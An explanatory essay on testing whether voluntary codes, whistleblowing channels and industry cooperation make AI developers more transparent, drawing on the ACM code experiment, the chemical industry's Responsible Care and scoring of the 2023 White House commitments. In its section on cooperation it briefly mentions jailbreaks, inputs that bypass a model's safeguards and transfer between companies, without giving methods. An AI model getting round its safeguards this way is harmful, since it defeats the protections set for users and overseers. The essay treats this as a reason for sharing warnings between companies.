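# Whether codes of conduct, reporting channels and cross-sector cooperation make AI more transparent and trustworthy

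## What the measures are and how their effect can be tested

Codes of conduct, reporting channels and cross-sector cooperation are ways to make developers of artificial intelligence (AI) more open and careful without waiting for a law to cover every case. They matter most for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies know far more about their systems than anyone else does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which looks at AI systems that companies use only in-house, describes information as flowing only from the company outward, and only when the company chooses to release it. A regulator may not know that such a system exists, let alone what it can do.

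Chemical makers, banks and airlines had codes of conduct, hotlines and shared safety schemes long before AI companies did. Researchers who study voluntary environmental programmes have worked for decades on how to tell whether a scheme changes anything, and most of the problems they met also apply to AI companies.

### Codes, channels and cooperation

A code of conduct is a written set of rules or principles that a profession, company or group of companies says it will follow. It matters a good deal who wrote the code and who can act on a breach.

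Professional codes apply to individuals, whoever employs them. The Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery, a membership society for people who work in computing, is meant for all computing professionals, including students (ACM, 2018). It also serves as a basis for remedies when someone violates it. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) lists what usually turns an occupation into a profession: training or certification, and often a code and a membership body. Computing has a code and a membership body, but nobody needs a licence to write software. This limits the remedies, because a programmer who loses ACM membership can still keep their job.

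A company code covers one firm. One example is Microsoft's framework for its most capable models, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length. Microsoft writes the rules and also decides whether it has kept them. In the framework, it lists the dangerous capabilities it tracks, such as offensive cyber operations, and promises to publish information about evaluations, except where publication would create security risks or expose commercial secrets.

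Companies can also make promises to a government, as several AI developers did to the White House in 2023. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment, meaning that no law requires the company to make it and the promise alone does not legally oblige the company to keep it. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, sort environmental schemes by whether the terms are set by a government that invites firms to join, by negotiation between government and firms, or by firms or their trade associations alone. Government involvement can matter even without a penalty clause. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, points out that an open or implied threat of regulation often stands behind a negotiated agreement. If companies keep their promises because of that threat, their compliance with the same text could change from one administration to the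 next.

A code could change behaviour inside a company by giving staff something to cite when they object to a request. *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, in The Conversation, reports a young programmer's reaction to the ACM code: the next time the boss made a certain kind of request, the programmer would know what to answer. The anecdote illustrates the mechanism, though it reports only an intention. A code also gives outsiders a standard for judging the company. Once a company has published a rule about testing, a critic can say that a release broke the rule, rather than only that it looked hasty. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, expect companies to compete on safety once they publish their safety measures and others verify them, because any departure would then be visible.

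Compliance with a code can be checked only if its rules are specific enough to break. An auditor cannot check a promise to "develop AI responsibly", for example. In a review of AI self-regulation prepared for Microsoft, RAND Europe distinguishes codes, which set out principles or requirements, from labels and certificates, which come with criteria and usually an audit.

Reporting channels exist because the people who know about a danger often can't act on it. A reporting channel is a way to report suspected wrongdoing or danger, either inside the organisation or to an outside body. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, offers staff an anonymous line and possible escalation to a committee of the board. An advice channel offers confidential or expert guidance on a concern without requiring a report. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to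 someone able to act.

Employees usually raise concerns with a manager, who may be the person who promised the launch date. A reporting channel lets them bypass that manager. If it leads outside the company, it can also bring out information the company keeps secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the most important reason to take whistleblowing seriously in AI, since trade secrets and other intellectual property protections can keep crucial facts from everyone outside the company.

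Reporting channels rely partly on codes of conduct, because a written policy gives staff a specific breach to report rather than a general concern. The law may not protect them for reporting it, however. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Some channels are now mandatory. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report.

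Cross-sector cooperation means joint work on safety or disclosure among companies, governments, researchers and civil society. One example is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor uses a machine learning model to find news stories about AI incidents (harmful or dangerous events) and compiles them in a public collection. It requires very little of companies and mostly covers incidents that journalists have already reported. A fuller scheme would collect incident reports from the developers themselves.

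Companies that cooperate can learn from each other's failures. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's model can often be reused on others, so a warning is useful to rivals as well. Cooperation also allows external evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices, to look for problems that the developer missed or would prefer not to find. How far their findings can be trusted depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator is in a weak position to report bad news if the developer pays it, gives it only a few days with the model and requires it to get permission to publish.

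### Transparency, trustworthiness and public trust

Transparency, trustworthiness and public trust are different outcomes, though people who defend these measures often combine them by saying the measures will "build trust". Transparency is how much accurate and useful information about an AI system and its developer reaches people outside the company. Trustworthiness is how far the system or developer deserves to be relied on. Public trust is whether people do rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever is trusted. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury et al., 2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems.

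Transparency, safety practice and public trust can each change without the others. For example, a developer might publish a long, accurate account of how it released a model with half the planned safety tests unfinished. The developer would be much more transparent, but its testing would be as poor as before. Public trust might fall because of what the account contains, or rise because people like candour.

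O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, judge trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability. The imaginary developer does well on honesty by documenting its own incompetence, but someone deciding whether to use the model should care mainly about competence.

A developer that tightens access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy, and tells nobody becomes more trustworthy but no more transparent. Trust can also rise without any gain in trustworthiness or transparency, for instance after a publicized signing ceremony. O'Neill and Bardrick use the financier Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors for almost two decades, as the standard case of misplaced trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person can be justified in trusting someone who turns out not to deserve it, as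 an investor would be who relied on a convincing forged audit.

O'Neill and Bardrick argue that the goal should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, rather than simply more trust. In their view, a reporting channel that exposed careless testing and made the public warier would be a success, even though it would look like a failure if judged by an opinion poll.

Researchers disagree about how closely transparency and trustworthiness are related. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, describes a tension between authors who base trustworthiness on openness and authors who base it on demonstrated reliability, even if the system is opaque. If openness is what makes a developer trustworthy, a code that gets companies to publish more makes them more trustworthy by definition, so its effect on trustworthiness can't be tested separately.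 Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient without verification. They also discuss the concern that companies will keep disclosing information without improving anything of substance, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Testing whether this happens requires separate definitions of transparency and trustworthiness.

### Who signs, and what signing changes

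Coglianese and Nash break the effect of a voluntary scheme into two parts, how many firms join and how much the scheme changes the average member. A demanding code that two companies sign may achieve less than a modest one that everybody signs. Frontier AI is unusual because so few companies develop it that a scheme can enrol nearly all of them. That helps coverage but makes the scheme's effect harder to evaluate, because almost no companies are left outside it for comparison.

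Even when there is a comparison group, companies that join a scheme usually differ from those that don't in ways that existed before anyone joined. This is called a selection effect. A company that already publishes its test results will sign a promise to publish them because it gives up almost nothing, while a secretive company would have to change and may stay away. The traits that lead a firm to join also shape what it does afterwards. Coglianese and Nash add that evaluators seldom have a baseline from before the scheme began, or matching data on non-members.

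The following example and its numbers are invented. An independent group scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose, once before some of them sign a code and once after.

| Invented average scores | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 68 | 70 | +2 |
| Companies that did not | 38 | 40 | +2 |

Anyone who looks only at the later scores sees 70 against 40 and may credit the code with 30 points. But the gap was 30 points before anyone signed. Looking only at the signatories gives a gain of 2 points, which is also too generous, because the other companies gained 2 points without signing. The estimate that uses all four numbers subtracts one change from the other:

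(70 − 68) − (40 − 38) = 0

Difference-in-differences compares the change among companies that signed a code with the change among those that didn't. If the signers improved no more than the others, the comparison shows no effect from signing. *Differences in Differences* (Cameron, 2024) contrasts this method with the simpler one of comparing two groups at one moment. The Incidental Economist's *Methods* explains that if things were already improving, a plain before-and-after comparison attributes the earlier trend to the new policy.

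The estimate of zero assumes that the signatories' average would have risen by the same 2 points as everyone else's if they had not signed. This assumption is known as parallel trends, and nobody can observe directly whether it holds. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that competition was pushing the leading companies towards secrecy, and that their average would have fallen from 68 to 65 without the code. The code's effect would then be 5 points, which the formula would miss. The formula also fails if the code affected companies that never signed it. For example, the others may have risen from 38 to 40 because customers saw what the signatories published and started asking every developer for the same. Scores from several earlier years would show whether the two groups had been moving together, which would help with the first problem but less with the second.

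Self-selection can make a scheme look either better or worse than it is. Harrison describes a disagreement among evaluators of energy conservation programmes. Some thought that the firms that joined were those that could change cheaply, which would inflate the apparent benefit. Another argued that joiners might be the firms with the most to gain, which would have done less than non-joiners without the programme. In that case, comparing joiners with non-joiners understates the programme's effect. An AI company that signs a code because its reputation is poor would fit the second pattern.

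The choice of starting date also affects the result. If the invented signatories had stood at 60 two years before they signed, an evaluator who started there would report a gain of 10 points, 8 of which came before the code. Harrison ranks the possible baselines by difficulty. Comparing with a past year is easiest, but it tends to overstate success. Comparing with what would have happened anyway is harder, and comparing with what another policy, such as a binding rule, would have achieved is hardest. A legislator choosing between a pledge and a law needs that last comparison. Laws also complicate the simpler comparisons. If a company opens an anonymous channel because SB 53 requires one, the channel is not evidence that the company's earlier voluntary pledge worked.

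### Measuring disclosure and measuring conduct

These calculations assume that the score is a suitable measure. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) studied environmental leadership programmes that also have social goals, such as improving business culture. They list choosing an appropriate measure and determining whether the programme achieved its goal among the core challenges. For AI, the most common mistake is to measure what companies publish and draw conclusions about what they do. If the hypothetical signatories' disclosure scores had risen from 68 to 80 while the other companies' scores rose from 38 to 40, the code would plausibly have added 10 points of disclosure. That increase could mean that the signatories ran better tests, but it could equally mean that they wrote up tests they were already running.

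Scoring documents makes it easy to mistake a promise for a practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores companies partly on whether they have a strong speak-up culture. For Microsoft, it quotes as evidence a sentence from the company's own framework, which tells employees that they can report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. The sentence is good evidence that Microsoft has made the promise, but reading the framework cannot show whether an engineer there would dare to use the channel. Publishing such policies is still useful. AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to release their internal whistleblowing policies, calls transparency a first step in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) because it lets outsiders evaluate the policy.

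Harrison distinguishes between outputs, outcomes and impacts. Outputs are activities, such as inspections, and are easy to count. Outcomes are what the activities should change, such as emissions. Impacts are the effects on health or the environment. In AI, a published framework or a completed test is an output, a model that resists misuse better is an outcome, and fewer people harmed is an impact. Evaluators tend to measure outputs because those are what they have data on. Harrison also compares firms that evaluate their own schemes to students who write and grade their own exams. The measure should therefore come from someone outside the firm wherever possible.

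Some obvious counts are hard to interpret even when outsiders collect them. A rise in reports through a channel could mean that more is going wrong, or that staff are no longer afraid to report it. The number of published incidents rises when systems fail more often, but also when companies disclose more. It is more informative to follow individual cases and record whether a report reached someone with the power to delay a release, whether the release then changed, and what happened to the person who reported. To test a code of conduct, an external evaluator could try the same attacks on the models of signatories and non-signatories, before and after the signing, and publish the results without asking either group for permission. The models would also change between the two rounds, so a signatory's improvement would be evidence for the code only where it exceeded the improvement among non-signatories.

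## Two tests of codes: software developers and chemical companies

In two cases that are useful for thinking about AI, researchers have compared people or companies under a code with others outside it. The codes are the ACM code of ethics, which is meant for individual programmers, and Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry wrote for its own companies, who handle dangerous technology and share a reputation.

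### The ACM code experiment

The ACM describes its code as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested that description experimentally. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

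They had first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions at work, but found that people might not remember any or want to discuss them face to face. So they took real dilemmas from a question-and-answer site for programmers, added some from an older study of business students, and tested 21 scenarios on nine graduate students. They kept 11 and, for most of these, favoured scenarios on which the graduate students had disagreed, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice.

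One scenario resembles a dispute in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home, then left for a competitor, Uber. In the study's version, a developer who wants to keep working can either download the data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. Participants picked one option or said they were unsure.

All participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then answered the same 11 scenarios.

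For each scenario, the researchers compared the two groups' answers with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which works on ranks and doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. Running 11 tests gives chance 11 opportunities to produce a difference, so they also applied a correction that limits the share of false alarms. No scenario showed a statistically significant difference, either among students or among professionals. Three of the professionals' results give an idea of the range:

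| Answer counted | Saw the code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Stay late rather than take the data home | 41 of 49 (84%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Build software that evades a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| First option in another intellectual property scenario | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) |

The last row has the widest gap among professionals, at 21 points. Students showed almost no gap in the same scenario (13 of 29 against 16 of 34), so the gap among professionals could plausibly be due to chance.

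The middle row comes from a scenario modelled on "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. The study labels the answers only A and B, but just one of them can mean agreeing to build the software, given its statement that no student who recognised the scandal would do so. If that reading is right, about two in five professionals were willing to build it, with or without the code of conduct.

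Nineteen students mentioned the Dieselgate scandal, and the others were more likely to say they would build the software (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that vivid cases might influence developers where a code does not. That is worth testing, but they did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

### How much the null result shows

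The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages near 50 is about 19 points either way. An effect on one decision in ten could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is evidence against a large effect, at least from reading the code once.

The control group also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. If the reminder itself changed people's answers, it would have changed them in both groups. Thirty-nine of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, and any influence it had on them over the years would also appear in both groups.

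Participants' exposure to the code was brief. The researchers tracked students' use of the web page and repeated the analysis with only those who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the project description. This removed two people from the code group and did not change the results, though thirty seconds is a lenient threshold. They didn't track the professionals, for privacy reasons.

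The study also measured what people said they would do, and it's hard to know which way this biases the result. People may describe themselves as more ethical than they are, which leaves less room for a code to improve their answers. Nobody in the experiment had to refuse a boss, either. At work, a deadline might lead people to ignore the code, or it might be exactly when a written rule helps, as with the young programmer who expected to cite the ACM code to a boss.

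### Company codes and AI principles

An employer can discipline staff who break its code, so company codes might work better. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, attribute such conflicting results to varying definitions, weak data and methods, and a lack of theory. For example, two researchers could study the same companies and reach opposite conclusions if one counts every published code and the other counts only codes that staff are trained to use.

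In pooled studies of corporate crime, codes show a positive effect on decisions and behaviour, as do enforcement and support from top management. The ACM null result is therefore not typical of the field. It is closer to what the research suggests will happen when people read a code and then hear nothing more about it.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, separated the existence of a code from what a company does with it. The existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour he studied. The model explained 32% of it when he added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers built it into the organisation. These figures measure association, and a well-run company may communicate its code better and also have less misconduct for other reasons. Kaptein also found that codes were counterproductive under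 some conditions.

A company can adopt a code of conduct without enforcing it. Enforcement means that someone checks what staff do and that breaches have consequences. Studies that record only whether a code exists group companies that enforce their codes with companies that do not.

*Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles* (Kelley, 2022) draws on interviews with 49 employees who work with AI at 24 financial organisations in 11 countries. It identifies eleven components of effective adoption. Seven are familiar from business codes: communication, management support, training, an ethics officer or committee, a reporting mechanism, enforcement and measurement.

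The other four concern the practical work of building AI. Staff wanted checklists or similar guidance that turned principles into steps, and technical infrastructure with a complete inventory of the company's AI projects. Without an inventory, a bank can't be sure every model has gone through the checklist. Staff also favoured centralised AI teams and a mix of disciplines.

Almost everyone interviewed said they would use the whistleblower line to report a deliberate breach. They didn't think it would work for an accidental one, such as a model that turned out to treat customers unfairly, and they knew of no formal alternative. About a quarter of the organisations used audits to follow up on their principles, and only a couple measured adherence.

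Kelley's study can't show that any of the eleven components changes conduct, because it records the opinions of people in one industry. She reached many of them through colleagues' recommendations, and participants may have wanted to give respectable answers. Still, the study helps explain how a company can adopt principles sincerely and see little change. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports interview research by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon which suggests that organisations may not notice when this happens.

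The supply of practical help is uneven too. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined 938 tools in an OECD catalogue and found that educational ones, such as training programmes, were the least common. The 24 certification schemes and quality marks among them mostly apply to testing and operation, after a team has made its main design choices.

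Companies can also have reasons to adopt principles whether or not they follow them. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and linked them to data on job postings, publications and patents. They argue that competition for AI scientists, many of whom advocate responsible practices, pushes firms to commit to such practices. A firm might make a commitment to attract recruits and not keep it, but the commitment could also bring in people who insist that the firm keep it.

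### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

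Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes set requirements for what firms did but not for the results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

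Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress every year and sent the grades to the association with the chief executive's signature. The association could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts how far companies can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

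Two features suggested the scheme might work anyway. Chief executives met regularly, so a laggard could expect some embarrassment in front of its peers, and members could share money-saving ways to cut waste. The opposite prediction was that polluters would join for the reputation and then make less effort to cut pollution, because outsiders would find it harder to tell them from other companies.

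### Emissions of members and non-members

King and Lenox could test these predictions because American law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report when someone spills it. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A facility's total is

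E = Σ (toxicity weight × pounds released), summed over all chemicals.

Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each narrow branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size. A plant's relative emissions are then

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

which they put on a standard scale. A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than its size and product would predict. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured improvement as the fall in the firm's score from one year to the next.

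The firms that joined were larger and better known, and dirtier than comparable firms. Because members started from a different position, and the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, the useful comparison is between members' and non-members' rates of improvement.

Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the standard scale, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. However, most firms never changed status, so this estimate depends on the few that did.

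A further comparison brought in the years before the programme. Among non-members, the yearly rate at which total emissions fell was about 11 percentage points higher in 1990–96 than in 1987–89. Among members it was only about 2 points higher. The difference-in-differences is

2 − 11 = −9 percentage points a year,

and it stayed significant with fixed effects. It doesn't follow that the code made members worse. Responsible Care may have helped non-members more, for example by drawing critics' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly in 1990, or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. King and Lenox are more confident that members did not improve faster than non-members than that joining slowed them down.

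Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise parts of this analysis. Some of its production figures are unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also deal with self-selection differently, using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might make the company more likely to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant would then belong to a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so that plant's emissions could be used to estimate the effect of membership. The method fails if a clean-up in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

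The version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the scheme. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution only under some specifications. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much, if at all, it raised pollution.

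### Accidents, reputation and disclosure

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a very different result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates are in the code's favour, but they differ so much that the 69.3% figure shouldn't be quoted alone.

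The contrast with emissions may arise because firms have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion injures a company's workers and destroys its equipment, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that safety requirements may be in every facility's interest. They also ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. Either the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or the rest of the industry caught up.

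Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its programme. This protection was valuable to members, but it does not show that they polluted less. If outsiders blamed other members less because they believed the code had made them cleaner, the emissions studies suggest that this belief was mistaken.

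Members had also promised to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, checked by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies. Li and colleagues recount that 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but these weren't audits and didn't identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information that the programme required.

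### Outside certification

From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an independent third party every three years. If self-grading had been the main problem, members' performance should then have improved relative to other companies'.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) tested this with 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Their 2014 working paper cited an early draft in which emissions fell after certification, but the published analysis doesn't support that finding.

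These results show that bringing in outsiders is not enough by itself, though certification may have helped some plants. The certifiers examined management practices, and a plant can have an orderly procedure for reviewing its emissions without reducing them.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members over the same years, nobody can tell how much of that reduction Responsible Care caused.

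### Codes without monitoring or sanctions

Both studies compared people or firms under a code with others outside it, and neither code was strongly enforced. In the ACM experiment, nobody would find out whether the imaginary lead developer had followed the code. Chemical companies assessed their own compliance for more than a decade and had little reason to fear expulsion. The studies have different weaknesses, so a single flaw in method is unlikely to explain why neither found a benefit. McNamara and colleagues assigned the code at random but measured only intentions, while King and Lenox measured reported emissions but studied firms that had chosen whether to join.

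The American nuclear industry's scheme was stronger. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few and faced little economic competition. Frontier AI developers are few too, but they compete intensely, so a similar scheme would put more strain on them.

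King and Lenox conclude that a voluntary code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. These outsiders need to see how each firm performs, which was possible in the chemical industry because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. An AI code would be easier to enforce and evaluate if signatories and non-signatories had to report the same kinds of safety incidents and test results.

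## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

Seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary safety commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. In September 2026, six companies signed a shorter set of safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking either set of commitments. Researchers have already scored the 2023 signatories, while the Accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026.

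### The eight commitments of 2023

The companies promised to make products safe before releasing them, to secure their systems and to earn public trust. They made eight commitments under those headings, some much more specific than others. The right-hand column shows how many yes-or-no questions researchers later drew from each commitment.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
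| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders deliberately try to make models fail, on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 |
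| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety evaluations | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children and empower safety teams | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education | 3 |

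The July text covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each signatory's own most advanced model, which suited companies with less advanced models.

Signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. No one was assigned to check whether companies kept them.

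### How researchers scored 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the text. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To earn the point for empowering its team, a company had to name the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

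The researchers accepted only what companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They began with documents such as technical reports, blog posts and safety frameworks, then used an AI search tool to find more and reviewed its links themselves. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two members of Wang's team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is low for questions written to have clear answers. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

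A company's score is its number of points divided by 30. For the highest and lowest scorers:

OpenAI: 25 ÷ 30 = 83.3%

Apple: 4 ÷ 30 = 13.3%

OpenAI did not earn the points for detecting insider threats, reporting limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety teams and helping citizens understand AI. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, which partly explains its score.

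| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.4%, Adobe 36.7%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues reported an average of 53.3% across all 16 companies in the results section of the final version, published in conference proceedings in October 2025. They gave 54% in that version's abstract and 52% in the abstract on the conference's website. The individual scores average 52.5%, and the September scores in the table also average slightly less than the published 44.6%. A misprint in one company's score could explain both differences. These discrepancies don't change the broad result that companies publicly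 documented about half of what they had promised.

### Model weights and outside reports

Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 points available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Google and Amazon earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none:

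8 ÷ 48 = 16.7%, or about 17%

The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores support the abstract's figure of 17%. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

Companies also scored poorly on third-party reporting, at 34.4%, and eight scored zero. This is more worrying than a low score on securing model weights, because companies have good reasons to keep their security details private but none to hide a bounty scheme. A bounty works only if researchers know it exists. Some may also stay away because they fear legal action for probing a model without permission.

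The wording required little even of companies that did have a scheme. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which marked the first anniversary of the commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their bounties, but he thought that a bounty excluding many problems with models still arguably complied. He also criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models, yet OpenAI later earned both points for third-party reporting. Either OpenAI had improved its scheme by the cut-off or Wang and colleagues applied a looser standard than his.

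Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed for every risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two to share non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### Why silence scores zero

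A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Suppose a company keeps its weights on isolated computers, limits access to ten people and watches for unusual copying, but publishes nothing about these measures. It would earn none of the three points for weight security, the same as a company that left its weights unprotected.

This rule is harsh, because public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, and that too much detail about security could help a thief. They defend the rule because the companies made these promises in public and can raise their own scores by disclosing more. Each of the points for weight security went to at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Still, the score measures transparency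 about the commitments much better than compliance with them.

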